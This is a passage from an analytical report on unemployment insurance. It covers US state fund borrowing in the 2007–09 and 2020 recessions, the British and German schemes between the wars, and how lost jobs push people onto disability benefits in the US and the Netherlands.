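Still, the multiple was a fair guide to which states would borrow in 2020. The department's tables imply that at least 15 of the 22 states below the standard at the start of that year went on to borrow, compared with at most eight of the 31 that met it. Georgia, Hawaii, Louisiana, Nevada, New Mexico and Virginia certainly met the standard but still borrowed. Their separate peak debts totaled about $2.4 billion, compared with $23.8 billion for California alone. The Boston Fed's *When the Tide Goes Out* also found a strong relationship between the condition of a state's fund and its borrowing during or after the 2007–2009 recession.

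### The long slump after 2007

At the start of that recession, only 19 of the 53 programmes met the standard, and 21 had less than half of what it required. *Summary of Literature Review* (Lee and Needels, 2018), a study for the Department of Labor, reports that the number of people starting regular benefits rose 84 percent between 2007 and 2009, from 7.7 million to 14.2 million. It also reports that the average time on benefits rose from 15.2 to 18.8 weeks, and the share of recipients who used up their entitlement rose from 35 to 53 percent. The annual cost of benefits grew faster than the number of new claimants, rising 146 percent from $32.4 billion to $79.6 billion.

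Thirty-six programmes borrowed from the Treasury. Their combined debt grew from less than $1 billion in early 2008 to $40 billion in March 2010 and peaked at $47 billion in 2011. The Century Foundation, a progressive think tank, calculates that the states' reserves net of debt fell from $38 billion in 2007 to minus $35 billion in 2010. The recession officially ended in June 2009, but unemployment did not fall below 9 percent until October 2011, which kept the funds under strain. By autumn 2019, only the Virgin Islands still had a federal loan.

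States could restore their funds by raising taxes or cutting benefits. Evermore (2025), in *Unemployment Insurance in a Crisis*, argues that the timing of the tax rises favoured cuts, because employers receive higher tax bills just as many unemployed people are finding work again. Employers therefore watch the scheme closely while claimants lose interest in it. Some legislatures passed laws to limit the tax rises that their existing rules would have produced.

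Since the 1960s, every state had offered at least 26 weeks of benefits. After 2011, nine lowered the maximum, in some cases to 12 weeks. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, that most states making such cuts had seriously underfunded their schemes before the recession. Other states tightened eligibility or let inflation reduce the real value of benefits. California's maximum weekly benefit was $450 in both 2008 and 2025.

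The share of jobless people receiving benefits fell to a record low of 26 percent in 2014, according to The Century Foundation. The cuts probably explain only part of that, because many people had been out of work long enough to use up any benefits they were entitled to. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labour movement, found no evidence that North Carolina's especially deep cuts had increased employment there, although one argument for shorter benefits is that they limit moral hazard by sending people back to work sooner.

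States that link their wage cap to average pay were less likely to borrow. Between 2008 and 2012, six of the 16 states with such a link borrowed, compared with 29 of the 35 without one. These figures do not prove that the link reduced borrowing, since a legislature willing to let taxes grow automatically may also be more careful in other ways.

### The short slump of 2020

In a clear example of correlated losses, the pandemic closed businesses across the country in March 2020, and new unemployment claims rose from 211,000 a week to 6.6 million. The previous record was 695,000, in October 1982, according to *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn’t* (Evermore, 2026), a brief for the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers' rights.

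| | 2007–2009 recession | 2020 recession |
|---|---|---|
| Programmes meeting the standard beforehand | 19 of 53 | 31 of 53 |
| People starting regular benefits | 7.7 million (2007) to 14.2 million (2009) | 5.1 million (fiscal 2019) to 29.7 million (fiscal 2020) |
| Regular benefits paid | $32.4 billion to $79.6 billion | $26.9 billion to $125.3 billion |
| Programmes that borrowed | 36 | 23 |
| Peak federal loans | $47 billion (2011) | $54.7 billion (April 2021) |

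Fewer states borrowed in 2020 even though the shock was much larger. More states had adequate reserves, and the slump was shorter. Regular benefits halved in fiscal 2021 and were below their 2019 level a year later. Many states also used federal pandemic aid to avoid or repay loans, so it is difficult to tell how well the reserves alone would have held up.

Federal advances to the states totalled $111.5 billion from January 2020 to the end of 2025. That is about twice the peak debt because states repay as tax comes in and then borrow again. California drew $59.4 billion, but its month-end debt never exceeded $23.8 billion.

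Regular benefits were only a small part of what the government paid. In March 2020 Congress created three temporary programmes, each for a different gap in the permanent scheme. The Congressional Research Service gives their final cost:

- Federal Pandemic Unemployment Compensation added $600 to every weekly benefit from late March to late July 2020, and $300 from late December 2020 to early September 2021. It cost $443.6 billion.
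- Pandemic Unemployment Assistance covered people whom the regular scheme excludes, such as the self-employed and gig workers. It cost $131.8 billion.
- Pandemic Emergency Unemployment Compensation gave extra weeks to people who had used up their other benefits. It cost $85.3 billion.

A fourth programme, for people with both wages and self-employment income, paid $79 million. All four programmes paid about $661 billion in total, while the states paid about $187 billion in regular benefits over fiscal 2020 and 2021, so the temporary federal programmes supplied nearly four-fifths of the money. Federal and state payments together were about eleven times the $75.3 billion that the states held in reserve at the end of 2025. No state was saving for payments on that scale, and it would be hard to argue that any should have been.

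### What the money did

Evermore reports that 53 million people received a total of $850 billion, or about $16,000 each. The supplement was meant to replace roughly all of a typical worker's lost wage, but because it was a flat sum, it was largest relative to wages for the low-paid. The average regular benefit in fiscal 2020 was $308 a week. A worker who received that amount after earning $616 a week got $908 with the supplement. Critics said this discouraged people from working. Montana announced in May 2021 that it would leave the programmes early, and other Republican-led states followed.

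Evermore cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that each dollar of unemployment benefit during the pandemic generated $1.92 of economic activity. The estimate depends on a judgement about what people would have spent without the money, and it does not measure how many families escaped poverty. Payments of this size must have kept many households solvent, particularly those with low wages and no savings. Evermore also credits the programmes with saving the economy, which is harder to establish because businesses were reopening and Congress was sending out other aid at the same time.

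Paying people went much less well. About half the states were still using programs written in COBOL, a language from the mid-20th century, and nearly every state's computer system crashed in April 2020. By May, international crime rings were filing false claims in large numbers. Some states stopped all payments while they worked out how to block the false claims, which left honest claimants waiting. Tens of thousands of people later received tax forms for benefits that criminals had collected in their names.

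Other mistakes came from the rules. Several states asked self-employed claimants only once whether the pandemic had put them out of work. In the autumn of 2020, the Department of Labor told states they needed an answer for every week. States then had to contact everyone who had claimed that year and treat those who did not reply as overpaid, even if they had been entitled to the money. At first the law did not let states forgive these overpayments.

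These problems predate the pandemic, which made them worse. The Congressional Research Service notes that the estimated rate of improper payments, which include honest errors as well as fraud, has exceeded 10 percent in 14 of the past 18 years. Congress was still responding to the fraud in June 2026, when the House passed a bill to give prosecutors ten years instead of five to bring cases.

States also entered both recessions short of money to run their schemes. Federal grants for administration depend partly on recent workload, so they shrink in good years, when states would have time to replace old systems. Needels, Hock and colleagues (2026) found in *Unemployment Insurance Administrative Costs Study* that these costs exceeded federal funding before the 2008 and 2020 recessions and that surpluses followed. In 2021 Congress provided $2 billion to improve the schemes, but later took back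 half. California sued the Trump administration in October 2026 for ending its share of such funding (Simmons 2026, *Calif. AG Rob Bonta Files Lawsuit Against Trump Admin for Terminating Funding*).

### Why Congress writes a new law each time

The permanent Extended Benefits programme, in place since 1970, has never been enough on its own. From 2008 to 2013, people began 6.6 million claims for Extended Benefits and 24.5 million for a temporary programme that Congress created alongside it.

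One problem is that the trigger used everywhere responds slowly, because it averages the insured unemployment rate over 13 weeks. If the rate jumped from 1.2 to 6 percent in a single week and stayed there, the average would take 11 weeks to reach the required 5 percent. In an ordinary recession the rate climbs gradually, so people who lost their jobs early can run out of benefits before the trigger activates.

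The extension also normally lasts only half as long as the state's regular benefits, so a state that cuts regular benefits to 12 weeks cuts the extension to six. That is far too short for a slump like the one after 2007. In April 2010, 45.5 percent of unemployed people had been out of work for at least 27 weeks, according to *Extending Unemployment Insurance Benefits in Recessions* (2021). With the temporary programme, some claimants could receive benefits for up to 99 weeks.

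States may adopt more sensitive triggers based on total unemployment, which includes unemployed people who are not claiming benefits. One such trigger adds 13 weeks of benefits when the rate reaches 6.5 percent and is at least 110 percent of its level in the same period of either of the previous two years. But states ordinarily pay half the cost of Extended Benefits, which gives them a reason not to adopt these triggers. When the federal government paid the full cost during the pandemic, 13 states adopted them and set them to expire when full federal funding ended.

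Congress also has a reason to wait for an emergency, because its budget practices require savings or taxes to pay for a permanent improvement but rarely for an emergency package. Federal commissions recommended better triggers in 1980 and 1996, but Congress has not made them permanent. The latest attempt, the U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), would change the triggers and have the federal government pay the full cost.

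Temporary laws can be tailored to a crisis, but they expire. *Extending Unemployment Compensation Benefits During Recessions* (Whittaker and Isaacs, 2013) lists eleven laws that amended the 2008 programme. In 2010 alone, benefits lapsed three times between laws. States told claimants to keep filing during the gaps, but many were confused and stopped, so staff had to check their eligibility again. In December 2020, President Trump signed an extension only hours before the deadline, and payments paused while states reprogrammed their computers.

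### The funds in 2026

On January 1, 2026, only 18 states met the minimum standard for reserves, down from 31 six years earlier, although unemployment had been close to 4 percent for four years. The costs of 2020 had emptied many states' funds and increased the reserves needed to meet the standard.

The national reserve of $75.3 billion is also unevenly spread. California, Texas and New York together held just $1.1 billion of it. Some funds are shrinking even without a recession. Massachusetts reported that its fund paid out $2.43 billion in 2025 and took in $1.46 billion.

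At the start of 2026, California owed the federal government $21.4 billion and had $20 million in its unemployment insurance fund. Interest on the debt for fiscal 2025 was $628 million. By the end of June the debt had fallen to $18.7 billion, but part of that fall may be seasonal, because employers pay most of the tax early in the year, before their workers' earnings pass the taxable limit.

The Department of Labor's outlook assumes that unemployment will average 4.0 percent in fiscal 2026, fall to 3.7 percent in 2027 and stay there until 2031, with no Extended Benefits in any year. Recent claims are consistent with the near-term assumptions. Vacar (2026), in *Unemployment claims drop to lowest since mid-July, though public anxiety remains*, reports that new applications fell to 196,000 in one week of September 2026. On its *Unemployment Insurance Outlook* page, the department cautions that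 its assumptions for later years reflect long-term trends and are not forecasts.

The projections therefore include no recession, from AI or any other cause. Even so, the department expects states to owe $9.6 billion at the end of fiscal 2031, eleven years after the pandemic recession.

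## Temporary and lasting unemployment: Britain and Germany between the wars

The slump of 2020 was larger than the one after 2007, but fewer American states had to borrow in it, partly because it was shorter. A shock's size is how far it raises unemployment, and its persistence is how long unemployment then stays high. Britain and Germany both introduced unemployment insurance to cover short periods without work, but mass unemployment then lasted for years in both countries.

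### Why a reserve cannot cover a lasting shock

Suppose a scheme insures one million workers and pays $12,000 for each full year of unemployment. In normal times 4 percent of them are out of work, so benefits cost $480 million a year. The 960,000 who have jobs each pay $500 a year, which covers the cost exactly. It also holds a reserve of $1.5 billion, or about three years of normal benefits.

Unemployment then jumps to 10 percent. Benefits rise to $1.2 billion a year, while contributions fall to $450 million because only 900,000 people are paying them. The scheme loses $750 million a year for as long as the shock lasts.

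| | Shock lasts one year | Shock lasts ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve | Falls to $750 million | Runs out after two years |
| Debt at the end | None | $6 billion, before interest |
| What restores balance | An extra $100 a worker, which refills the reserve in about eight years | During the shock, contributions of $1,333 a worker or benefits of only $4,500 a year |

Doubling the reserve would carry the scheme through four years instead of two. Borrowing also works only if the shock ends, because the scheme needs good years to repay the debt. If unemployment stays at 10 percent, someone must pay more or claimants must receive less.

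Scheme managers have to choose between waiting and adjusting before they know how long a shock will last. In the summer of 1929, a few months before the world depression began that autumn, a German labour ministry official said that the year's crisis was exceptional and would not recur (quoted in Adamy and Steffen's history of the German scheme, *„Arbeitsmarktpolitik“ in der Depression*, 1982).

### Britain's fund, 1911 to 1930

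Britain's first scheme, in 1911, covered about 2.25 million workers in trades such as building and shipbuilding, where short periods without work were common. Under the terms set out in *Economic Relief in Recession* (Luzardo-Luna and Paker 2024), the worker and the employer each paid 2.5 pence a week, and the state added 1⅔ pence. An unemployed worker received 7 shillings (84 pence) a week for at most 15 weeks a year. At those rates, contributions could support about 7.4 percent of the insured workers at a time, before running costs. Unemployment stayed low enough for the fund to grow from £3 million at the start of the First World War to £15 million at the end.

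In 1920 Parliament widened the scheme to 11.75 million people, including most manual workers outside farming and domestic service. According to Luzardo-Luna and Paker, the new benefits were based on unemployment of no more than 6.6 percent. The Social Security Administration's *Committee on Economic Security (CES)* gives the government actuary's estimate of average unemployment before the war as a little over 4.5 percent. The first figure may be a ceiling rather than an average, but unemployment averaged about 12 percent over the following decade, far above both.

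A severe slump hit the enlarged scheme almost at once, and in July 1921 the fund began to borrow from the Treasury. Hansard (1933), the official record of Parliament, gives its debt at the end of each financial year:

| Financial year | Debt (£ million) |
|---|---|
| 1921–22 | 13.95 |
| 1922–23 | 16.84 |
| 1923–24 | 10.45 |
| 1924–25 | 7.43 |
| 1925–26 | 7.18 |
| 1926–27 | 24.71 |
| 1927–28 | 24.53 |
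| 1928–29 | 35.96 |
| 1929–30 | 38.95 |
| 1930–31 | 75.39 |
| 1931–32 | 115.00 |
| 1932–33 | 115.00 |

The fund's debt more than halved between 1923 and 1926, although unemployment was far above what the planners had assumed. The government had raised contributions in 1921, and the fund could apparently cover benefits despite high unemployment once its income had adjusted. But it had little protection against a further shock, and its debt more than tripled in 1926–27, the year of the General Strike.

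Parliament also had to decide what to do about people who had used up their insurance benefits or had never qualified for any. Early in 1921, according to Hansard, more than 330,000 former servicemen were living on a separate payment that was running out, and the government proposed to bring them into the insurance scheme. From that year the fund paid "uncovenanted" benefit to people who had not made the usual contributions but were looking for work. Parliament renewed this benefit repeatedly and changed its name twice.

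Under an Act of 1927 it became transitional benefit. Claimants needed only eight contributions in the previous two years, or 30 at any time in the past. The Act allowed twelve months for the transition back to stricter rules. By June 1931 Parliament had extended this to 42 months, and the government was asking for 48. Between April 1928 and November 1931, benefit had essentially no time limit.

The fund's debt understates the cost of lasting unemployment. For benefit years that began after March 1929, taxpayers refunded what the fund spent on transitional payments. By October 1933 those refunds had reached £141 million, more than the debt.

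### The crisis of 1931

In June 1931 Margaret Bondfield, the minister of labour in a minority Labour government, asked Parliament to raise the limit on the fund's debt from £90 million to £115 million. Hansard (1931) records her estimates. With 2.5 million people on the unemployment register, the fund would take in £44.55 million and spend £84 million, even with taxpayers covering transitional benefit. It would reach the old limit by early July. How long the extra £25 million lasted would depend on the register:

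- With 2.5 million people unemployed, it would last until January 1932.
- With 2.75 million, it would last until November 1931.
- With 3 million, it would last until October 1931.

Registered unemployment already stood at 2.6 million. If unemployment rose by one-fifth, from 2.5 to 3 million, the loan would last about three months instead of six, because it had to cover only the gap between spending and income, and that gap grows faster in percentage terms than unemployment.

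A Royal Commission had just proposed four measures. Higher contributions would raise £9 million, lower benefits would save £8.7 million, and tighter rules for groups such as married women and seasonal workers would save £5 million. A limit of 26 weeks on insured benefit would cut the fund's spending by another £9.1 million, but Bondfield called this "not a saving so much as a transference", because taxpayers would have to support the people who reached the limit. Together the measures were worth £31.8 million, less than the gap of £39.45 million.

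Bondfield refused to adopt the main proposals before the commission's final report. She argued that higher contributions would burden already depressed industries and that lower benefits would single out the people least able to bear them. She also pointed out that most claimants had not been out of work for years. In February 1931, 36 percent of the men claiming benefit had been on the register continuously for four weeks or less, and another 43 percent for between four and 24 weeks. Mass unemployment can persist while the people out of work keep changing, and a fund saves nothing when one claimant finds work if someone else loses a job the same week.

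In July a committee under Sir George May, of the insurer Prudential, projected a government budget deficit of £120 million and recommended cutting benefit rates by one-fifth. Meanwhile, a financial crisis was spreading from Austria and Germany to the pound. *Crisis, Coalition and Cuts* (Sloman, 2011) describes how the Labour cabinet failed to agree on a smaller cut of 10 percent. On August 24 the prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, formed a National Government with Conservatives and Liberals to make the 10 percent cut. Sloman calculates that the projected deficit was only 3.1 percent of GDP, including the unemployment fund's £40 million deficit, which the budget did not normally count.

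The new government cut benefits by 10 percent, raised contributions and limited insured benefit to 26 weeks a year. Claimants once again needed 30 contributions in the previous two years. Those who fell outside these rules could apply for transitional payments, but only after a means test, an official check of their other resources. Local authorities ran the test much as they ran poor relief, although the national government funded the payments. Only about half of applicants received the full rate. Luzardo-Luna and Paker report that the changes excluded 800,000 people from the system.

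These cuts probably explain why the new borrowing lasted until March 31, 1932, longer than any of Bondfield's estimates. After that date the Treasury covered the fund's deficits with grants instead of loans. By November 1933 the fund had begun to repay its debt.

An Act of 1934 made the separation permanent. Insurance paid benefits as of right, for a limited time, to people with enough contributions. A new national body, the Unemployment Assistance Board, used tax money to support other unemployed people according to their household's needs. Because the economy was recovering and the insurance fund no longer had to support the long-term unemployed, Parliament raised insured workers' benefits and shortened their waiting periods over the next few years.

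### Germany's scheme for 700,000 people

Germany replaced means-tested unemployment relief with insurance on October 1, 1927. The new scheme covered about 17 million workers and gave them a legal right to up to 26 weeks of benefit. Contributions were 3 percent of wages. Employers and workers paid equal shares (Hansard, 1930). Planners expected 52.5 million marks a month in contributions and an average monthly benefit of 75 marks, which would pay for 700,000 claimants. They also planned a reserve large enough for one bad winter, which could support at least 600,000 more claimants for three months.

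The scheme had spent its entire reserve of 105 million marks by the end of 1928, according to Simon's *Unemployment* (1929), a contemporary account by a German writer on social policy. In late January 1929 the fund began to borrow from the national government, as the law allowed. That year it supported an average of 1.275 million people, but its contributions could pay for only 827,000. By March 1930 its deficit had reached 426 million marks.

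A modern introduction to Simon's article gives the contribution as 3 percent each from employers and workers, but the planners' figures rule this out. A total of 6 percent would imply an average insured wage of about 51 marks a month, which is less than the average benefit, while a total of 3 percent implies a plausible 103 marks. Adamy and Steffen sometimes describe the budget as sufficient for 700,000 to 800,000 claimants, and contributions alone would support the lower number. The same introduction says that unemployment passed five million in February 1930. That is far too early, since the average for the following financial year was 3.48 million. It probably passed five million for good in late 1931, and it peaked at 6.128 million in February 1932.

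The governing coalition could not agree on how to close the fund's deficit. The Social Democrats and the trade unions wanted higher contributions and a special levy on civil servants. The German People's Party, a coalition partner, resisted. The coalition temporarily raised the contribution to 3.5 percent in January 1930, but broke up in March while arguing over a further increase and over limits on the government's loans. Adamy and Steffen think this dispute triggered the break, but that the cause was disagreement over whether to find more money for benefits or cut benefits to fit the money available.

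The next chancellor, Heinrich Brüning, governed largely by emergency decree and did both. He raised the contribution to 4.5 percent in August 1930 and 6.5 percent in October, far above the level that had divided the coalition. He then ended the loans, and from April 1931 the fund had to cover its spending from contributions alone. With the rate capped at 6.5 percent, it could balance its budget only by paying out less. The number of contributors had fallen from 15.4 million in the 1929 financial year to 11.5 million in 1931, and those still in work were earning less.

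The maximum period of benefit fell from 26 weeks to 20 in October 1931. In June 1932 Brüning's successor, Franz von Papen, cut benefit rates by about a quarter and introduced a means test after six weeks of benefit. The average benefit fell from 81 marks a month in 1927 to 43 marks in late 1932, although prices had fallen too. By the time Hitler took power in January 1933, only 11 percent of the unemployed were receiving insurance benefits.

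Yet the fund took in 373 million marks more than it needed in the 1932 financial year, when 5.6 million people were registered as unemployed. The government used most of the surplus to pay for relief that taxes had previously funded.

### Did the insurance fail?

Neither country could pay the promised benefits out of contributions. Germany more than doubled its contribution rate on wages, but the one billion marks collected in 1932 would have paid the 1927 average benefit to only about one million people, fewer than one in five of the unemployed.

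Some economists go further and argue that insurance caused much of the unemployment. In 1931 the French economist Jacques Rueff argued in *The Times* that British benefits had stopped wages from falling after 1923, so employers could not afford to hire everyone who wanted work. Bondfield replied that if insurance had kept wages above starvation level, this was to its credit. Economists have debated the size of the effect since a 1979 paper revived the argument. Luzardo-Luna and Paker do not try to settle the debate, but they estimate that benefits typically replaced only about 28 to 38 percent of a single man's wage, depending on the sector. That makes it harder to believe that many single men preferred benefits to work, although men with dependants received more.

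Luzardo-Luna and Paker measure what the benefits did for incomes. Using published wage changes, they estimate men's monthly wages by industry and county in England and Wales from 1928 to 1932. They then calculate expected earnings, which allow for the chance of being out of work:

Expected earnings = wage × (1 − unemployment rate) + benefit × unemployment rate

Suppose wages are 100 in two counties, with unemployment of 10 percent in one and 30 percent in the other. Without benefits, expected earnings are 90 and 70. A flat benefit of 30 raises them to 93 and 79, so the gap between the counties shrinks from 20 to 14. In the real data, without benefits, inequality of expected earnings over the five years would have been 9.0 percent higher between industries and 32.2 percent higher between counties. The north of England and south Wales gained most from benefits.

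The benefits also reduced hardship. In 1931, even with benefits, average expected earnings were too low to keep a family out of poverty in 68 percent of industries. Without benefits, the share would have been more than 83 percent. These figures appear to use the poverty line for a couple with three children, although the text says two, so both shares are probably too high for the smaller family. The calculations also assume that wages and unemployment would have been the same without insurance, and leave out the poor relief that would have replaced some of the lost benefits. Still, the government paid out £249 million between 1930 and 1932, much of it to the places and industries in most trouble.

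In Germany, much of the damage may have come from the government's response to the slump. *Fatal Austerity* (Ettmeier, Kriwoluzky and colleagues, 2024) compares the actual path of the economy with a statistical estimate of its path without the five emergency decrees in which Brüning cut spending and raised taxes. By this estimate, the decrees reduced German GDP by more than 4 percent and put 1.94 million more people out of work. The study does not isolate the effect of cuts to unemployment benefits, which were only one part of the decrees.

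The estimate depends on the claim that Brüning was pursuing long-term aims, above all an end to Germany's war reparations, and was not reacting to the slump. That is hard to establish, because the slump had helped create the budget deficits he inherited. The estimated effect of the decrees on government spending is also very uncertain, which weakens the case that spending cuts did the harm. But even if the full 1.94 million is right, more than four million people would have been unemployed at the peak without the decrees. That is about six times the number the original contributions could support, so the fund would have run out of money even without austerity, though austerity made its problem worse.

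The historian Knut Borchardt argued in 1979 that Brüning had no real alternative, because a government with heavy foreign debts could not borrow more. Carl-Ludwig Holtfrerich and others disagreed, pointing to proposals for expansion from Brüning's own advisers. If Borchardt was right, Germany had lost its backstop as well as its reserve. Britain left the gold standard in September 1931, which helped its exporters and later allowed lower interest rates, and its depression was milder. Comparing the two countries therefore cannot show how much difference their insurance schemes made.

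By 1932 the German fund was doing very little to protect the unemployed, although its accounts were healthier than those of the British fund, which owed £115 million. The British fund failed as self-financing insurance, but for most of the slump it still got money to unemployed people effectively.

### From insurance to relief

In both countries, workers who used up their insurance benefits moved to tax-funded, means-tested relief. Germany had two tiers of this relief. The first was crisis relief, funded four-fifths by the national government and one-fifth by local authorities. People who exhausted crisis relief, or did not qualify for it, depended on local poor relief. In 1932 about two million people, or 37 percent of the registered unemployed, were on local relief, and it cost about three times as much as insurance benefits.

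Local authorities were poorly equipped to bear this cost, and many rural ones stopped paying relief altogether. The national government had to give local authorities 705 million marks in the 1932 financial year. Adamy and Steffen calculate that by 1931 the extra cost of crisis relief exceeded what the government saved by withdrawing from the insurance fund. The government eventually reduced its total spending on the unemployed, but only by cutting benefits further, taking the insurance surplus and imposing a new levy on workers.

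Separating insurance from relief protects the insurance fund and lets the recently unemployed collect benefits without a means test. It also divides people by how long they have been out of work, which in a lasting slump depends heavily on their trade. In June 1931, more than a million of the 2.6 million people on Britain's unemployment register came from mining, textiles, engineering and shipbuilding. A miner whose pit had closed could exhaust his insurance and face a means test no matter how hard he looked for work.

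The designers of American unemployment insurance knew the British case. According to the Social Security Administration, there was strong feeling in 1934 against mixing insurance with relief, as Britain had done after 1920. The designers planned insurance as a narrow first line of defence, with benefits for a limited number of weeks. They expected a large federal relief programme, including public jobs, to support people still out of work when their benefits ended.

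## Spillover between schemes: disability benefits when jobs disappear

In interwar Britain and Germany, people whose unemployment insurance ran out moved to tax-funded relief. Spillover is the movement of claimants from one scheme to another when their claims are refused or their benefits run out. It can also reach schemes that aren't meant for unemployment. Disability insurance covers illness and injury, but in the Netherlands it supported many workers laid off by shrinking industries, and American disability claims rise when jobs are scarce.

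### Independent illnesses and correlated claims

Most illnesses occur almost independently across households. A stroke in one household does not help predict a back injury in another, so the number of new impairments in a large workforce changes slowly outside an epidemic.

The number of claims can change much faster, because many people with impairments work. According to *How Did the Great Recession Affect the Disability Insurance Program?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, about 40 percent of applicants for American disability benefits have at least some ability to work. A bookkeeper with severe arthritis may work for years if her employer lets her rest when she needs to. If she loses that job and no other employer will do the same, a disability claim may be her best chance of a lasting income.

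Suppose that 50,000 of a million insured workers have an impairment serious enough to support a disability claim, but claim only if they lose their jobs. If 5 percent of them lose their jobs in an ordinary year, the scheme receives 2,500 claims. If 10 percent lose them in a recession, it receives 5,000, although nobody's health has changed. The claims are correlated because they all depend on the job market, even though the impairments are independent.

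### From layoff to a long stay on benefits

When American officials medically review a disability claim, they automatically approve applicants whose condition is on a list of more than 100 severe impairments. Other applicants qualify only if they cannot do their past jobs or any other work in the national economy.

Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2021), in *The effect of economic conditions on the disability insurance program*, followed all 10.2 million applications that reached medical review between October 2006 and December 2012, including appeals decided up to 2016. They used differences in when and how hard the recession of 2007 to 2009 hit each state. Unemployment reached 14.2 percent in Michigan but never rose above 4.8 percent in Nebraska. After allowing for lasting differences between states and for national changes from month to month, they estimated that each extra percentage point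 of unemployment led to 4,455 more applications a month nationwide, an increase of 3.3 percent.

Over 2008 to 2012, the recession led to nearly one million applications that people would not otherwise have made. It also brought forward another 400,000 by a few months. The additional applicants were less severely impaired than usual, and more of them had to appeal to win benefits:

| | Applications caused by the recession | All applications, 2006–2012 |
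|---|---|---|
| Approved at the first decision | 19.6% | 34.3% |
| Approved in the end | 41.8% | 54.3% |
| Share of awards won on appeal | 53% | 39% |

Only 9 percent of the additional applicants had a condition on the official list. Another 33 percent won benefits because their impairments limited what they could do and their skills did not transfer to other work. Claims filed in 2005 and appealed to a hearing before a judge took an average of 33.5 months from application to decision. Taking a substantial job during that time undermines an applicant's claim.

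About 416,000 people who would not otherwise have entered the scheme received benefits, making up 8.9 percent of all new beneficiaries in those years. They were 53 on average and could expect about 13 years of payments. Maestas and colleagues cite an estimate that only 3.7 percent of beneficiaries leave to return to work within ten years. They put the cost of the additional awards at $55.7 billion in present value, or $97.4 billion with the public health insurance that comes with disability benefits. The recession's effect on the unemployment funds was temporary, but it left the disability fund with costs lasting more than a decade.

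The size of the effect is uncertain. Maestas and colleagues found a response about half as large when they related application rates to unemployment rates instead of comparing numbers of people, though they doubt that the two figures are comparable. They also cite a study of tax records in which Yagan found no statistically clear effect of local unemployment shocks on disability receipt in 2015. The sample was aged 30 to 49 when the recession began, so it left out many of the older workers most likely to claim.

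There is also little sign that these people came from unemployment insurance. Maestas and colleagues cite research showing that longer unemployment benefits had no meaningful effect on disability applications in the recession, and that only about 1 percent of people awarded disability benefits had received unemployment benefits in the previous calendar year. That figure may miss earlier unemployment claims, because some disability awards take years. Still, the American evidence is much stronger for a link between lost jobs and disability claims than for spillover between the two schemes.

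### Coal, low-skilled work and Chinese imports

Coal regions offer a useful test because a boom or bust in one industry can change local pay without first changing people's health. In *The Impact of Economic Conditions on Participation in Disability Programs*, Black, Daniel and Sanders (2002) studied the American coal boom of the 1970s and the bust of the 1980s. Their estimates imply that a 10 percent fall in local earnings raised disability insurance payments by 3 to 4 percent. Payments from Supplemental Security Income, a means-tested scheme that also supports disabled people, rose by 4 to 7 percent. Payments fell as local earnings rose, even though a mining boom could have increased disability by putting more people in dangerous jobs.

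A slow decline in demand for some kinds of work can also move people onto disability benefits. Between 1984 and 2001, the share of non-elderly American adults on disability insurance rose by 60 percent, even though health was improving overall. Autor and Duggan (2003), in *The Rise in the Disability Rolls and the Decline in Unemployment*, attributed the rise to easier screening, weaker demand for less-skilled workers and an unforeseen increase in the replacement rate. They estimated that together these changes doubled the likelihood that a high-school dropout who lost a job would leave the labour force.

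People who leave the labour force no longer count as unemployed. Autor and Duggan estimated that this lowered the measured unemployment rate by half a percentage point, which could prevent a state from extending unemployment benefits. For example, a state that extends them when the rate reaches 6.5 percent would not do so if the measured rate were 6.3 percent instead of 6.8 percent.

Both of Autor and Duggan's estimates combine the effects of all three causes. Michaud and Wiczer (2018), in *The Disability Option*, used a model of workers' health and job prospects to isolate the effect of falling wages at the bottom of the pay scale. In the model, this decline raised disability awards by 27 percent in the 1980s and 1990s, and ageing became more important later.

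Chinese imports had a more sudden effect on manufacturing areas. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found in 2013 that disability payments rose in the areas most exposed to these imports. A 2014 study of individual workers found that some workers displaced by trade had moved onto disability benefits, even though the United States had a separate programme for them.

### The Dutch disability scheme

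When the Netherlands introduced disability insurance for employees in 1967, it expected 20,000 beneficiaries. By 1985 there were 764,000 (de Vos, Kapteyn and Kalwij 2012, *Disability Insurance and Labor Market Exit Routes of Older Workers*). *The Rise and Fall of Disability Insurance Enrollment in the Netherlands* (Koning and Lindeboom 2015) reports that the share of insured workers on benefit rose from 4 percent in the late 1960s to about 12 percent in the mid-1980s. Worsening health does not seem to explain the increase, because death rates among men in their early sixties fell in the 1980s and early 1990s while more of them went onto disability benefits (de Vos, Kapteyn and Kalwij 2012).

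Employers and workers both had reasons to prefer disability insurance to unemployment insurance. From 1985 both schemes replaced 70 percent of lost income, but disability benefits could continue until age 65 and did not require a job search. Collective agreements often raised disability benefits to 80 or 90 percent of the old wage for the first few years. An employer who dismissed a worker with very long service could owe three or four years' salary in severance pay. Until 1996, employers bore none of the cost of their workers' disability benefits directly.

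This was large-scale spillover, although many workers never claimed unemployment insurance. Koning and Lindeboom cite a study based on medical information that classed between 33 and 51 percent of disability beneficiaries in the 1980s as hidden unemployed. A later study estimated that about a quarter of new beneficiaries from 1993 to 2002 were hidden unemployed. That estimate is based on how claims responded to wages and to growth in each sector, so it may include some people who became ill because their workplace was struggling.

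Governments tried for two decades to reduce the numbers:

| Year | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Lower replacement rate, from 80 to 70 percent | Number of beneficiaries kept rising |
| 1993 | Lower benefits and new medical examinations for existing claimants | Private top-ups offset most of the benefit cut; the examinations ended after two years |
| 1996 | Employers pay sick workers' wages for a year | Less sickness absence |
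| 1998 | Employers' premiums rise with their own workers' claims | After an unexpected premium rise, a firm's new claims fell by about 15 percent |
| 2002 | Employer and worker must write a return-to-work plan within eight weeks | New awards fell from 1.4 percent of insured workers in 2001 to 0.8 percent in 2004 |
| 2004 | Employers pay sick workers' wages for two years | Probably strengthened the 2002 rules |
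| 2006 | Minimum loss of earning capacity rises from 15 to 35 percent | More refusals and fewer awards for partial disability |

By 2012, 7.2 percent of insured workers were on disability benefits, down from 11 percent in 2001. Koning and Lindeboom attribute the drop mainly to the return-to-work rules and the costs that employers now had to bear. The rules made employers act in the first weeks of an illness, when a return to work was most likely.

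Extra spending on unemployment insurance and social assistance offset about 30 percent of what the 1993 examinations saved. A regional experiment with stricter screening in the 2000s found no increase in unemployment claims. But the share of people in poor health who had neither a job nor disability benefits rose after the reforms.

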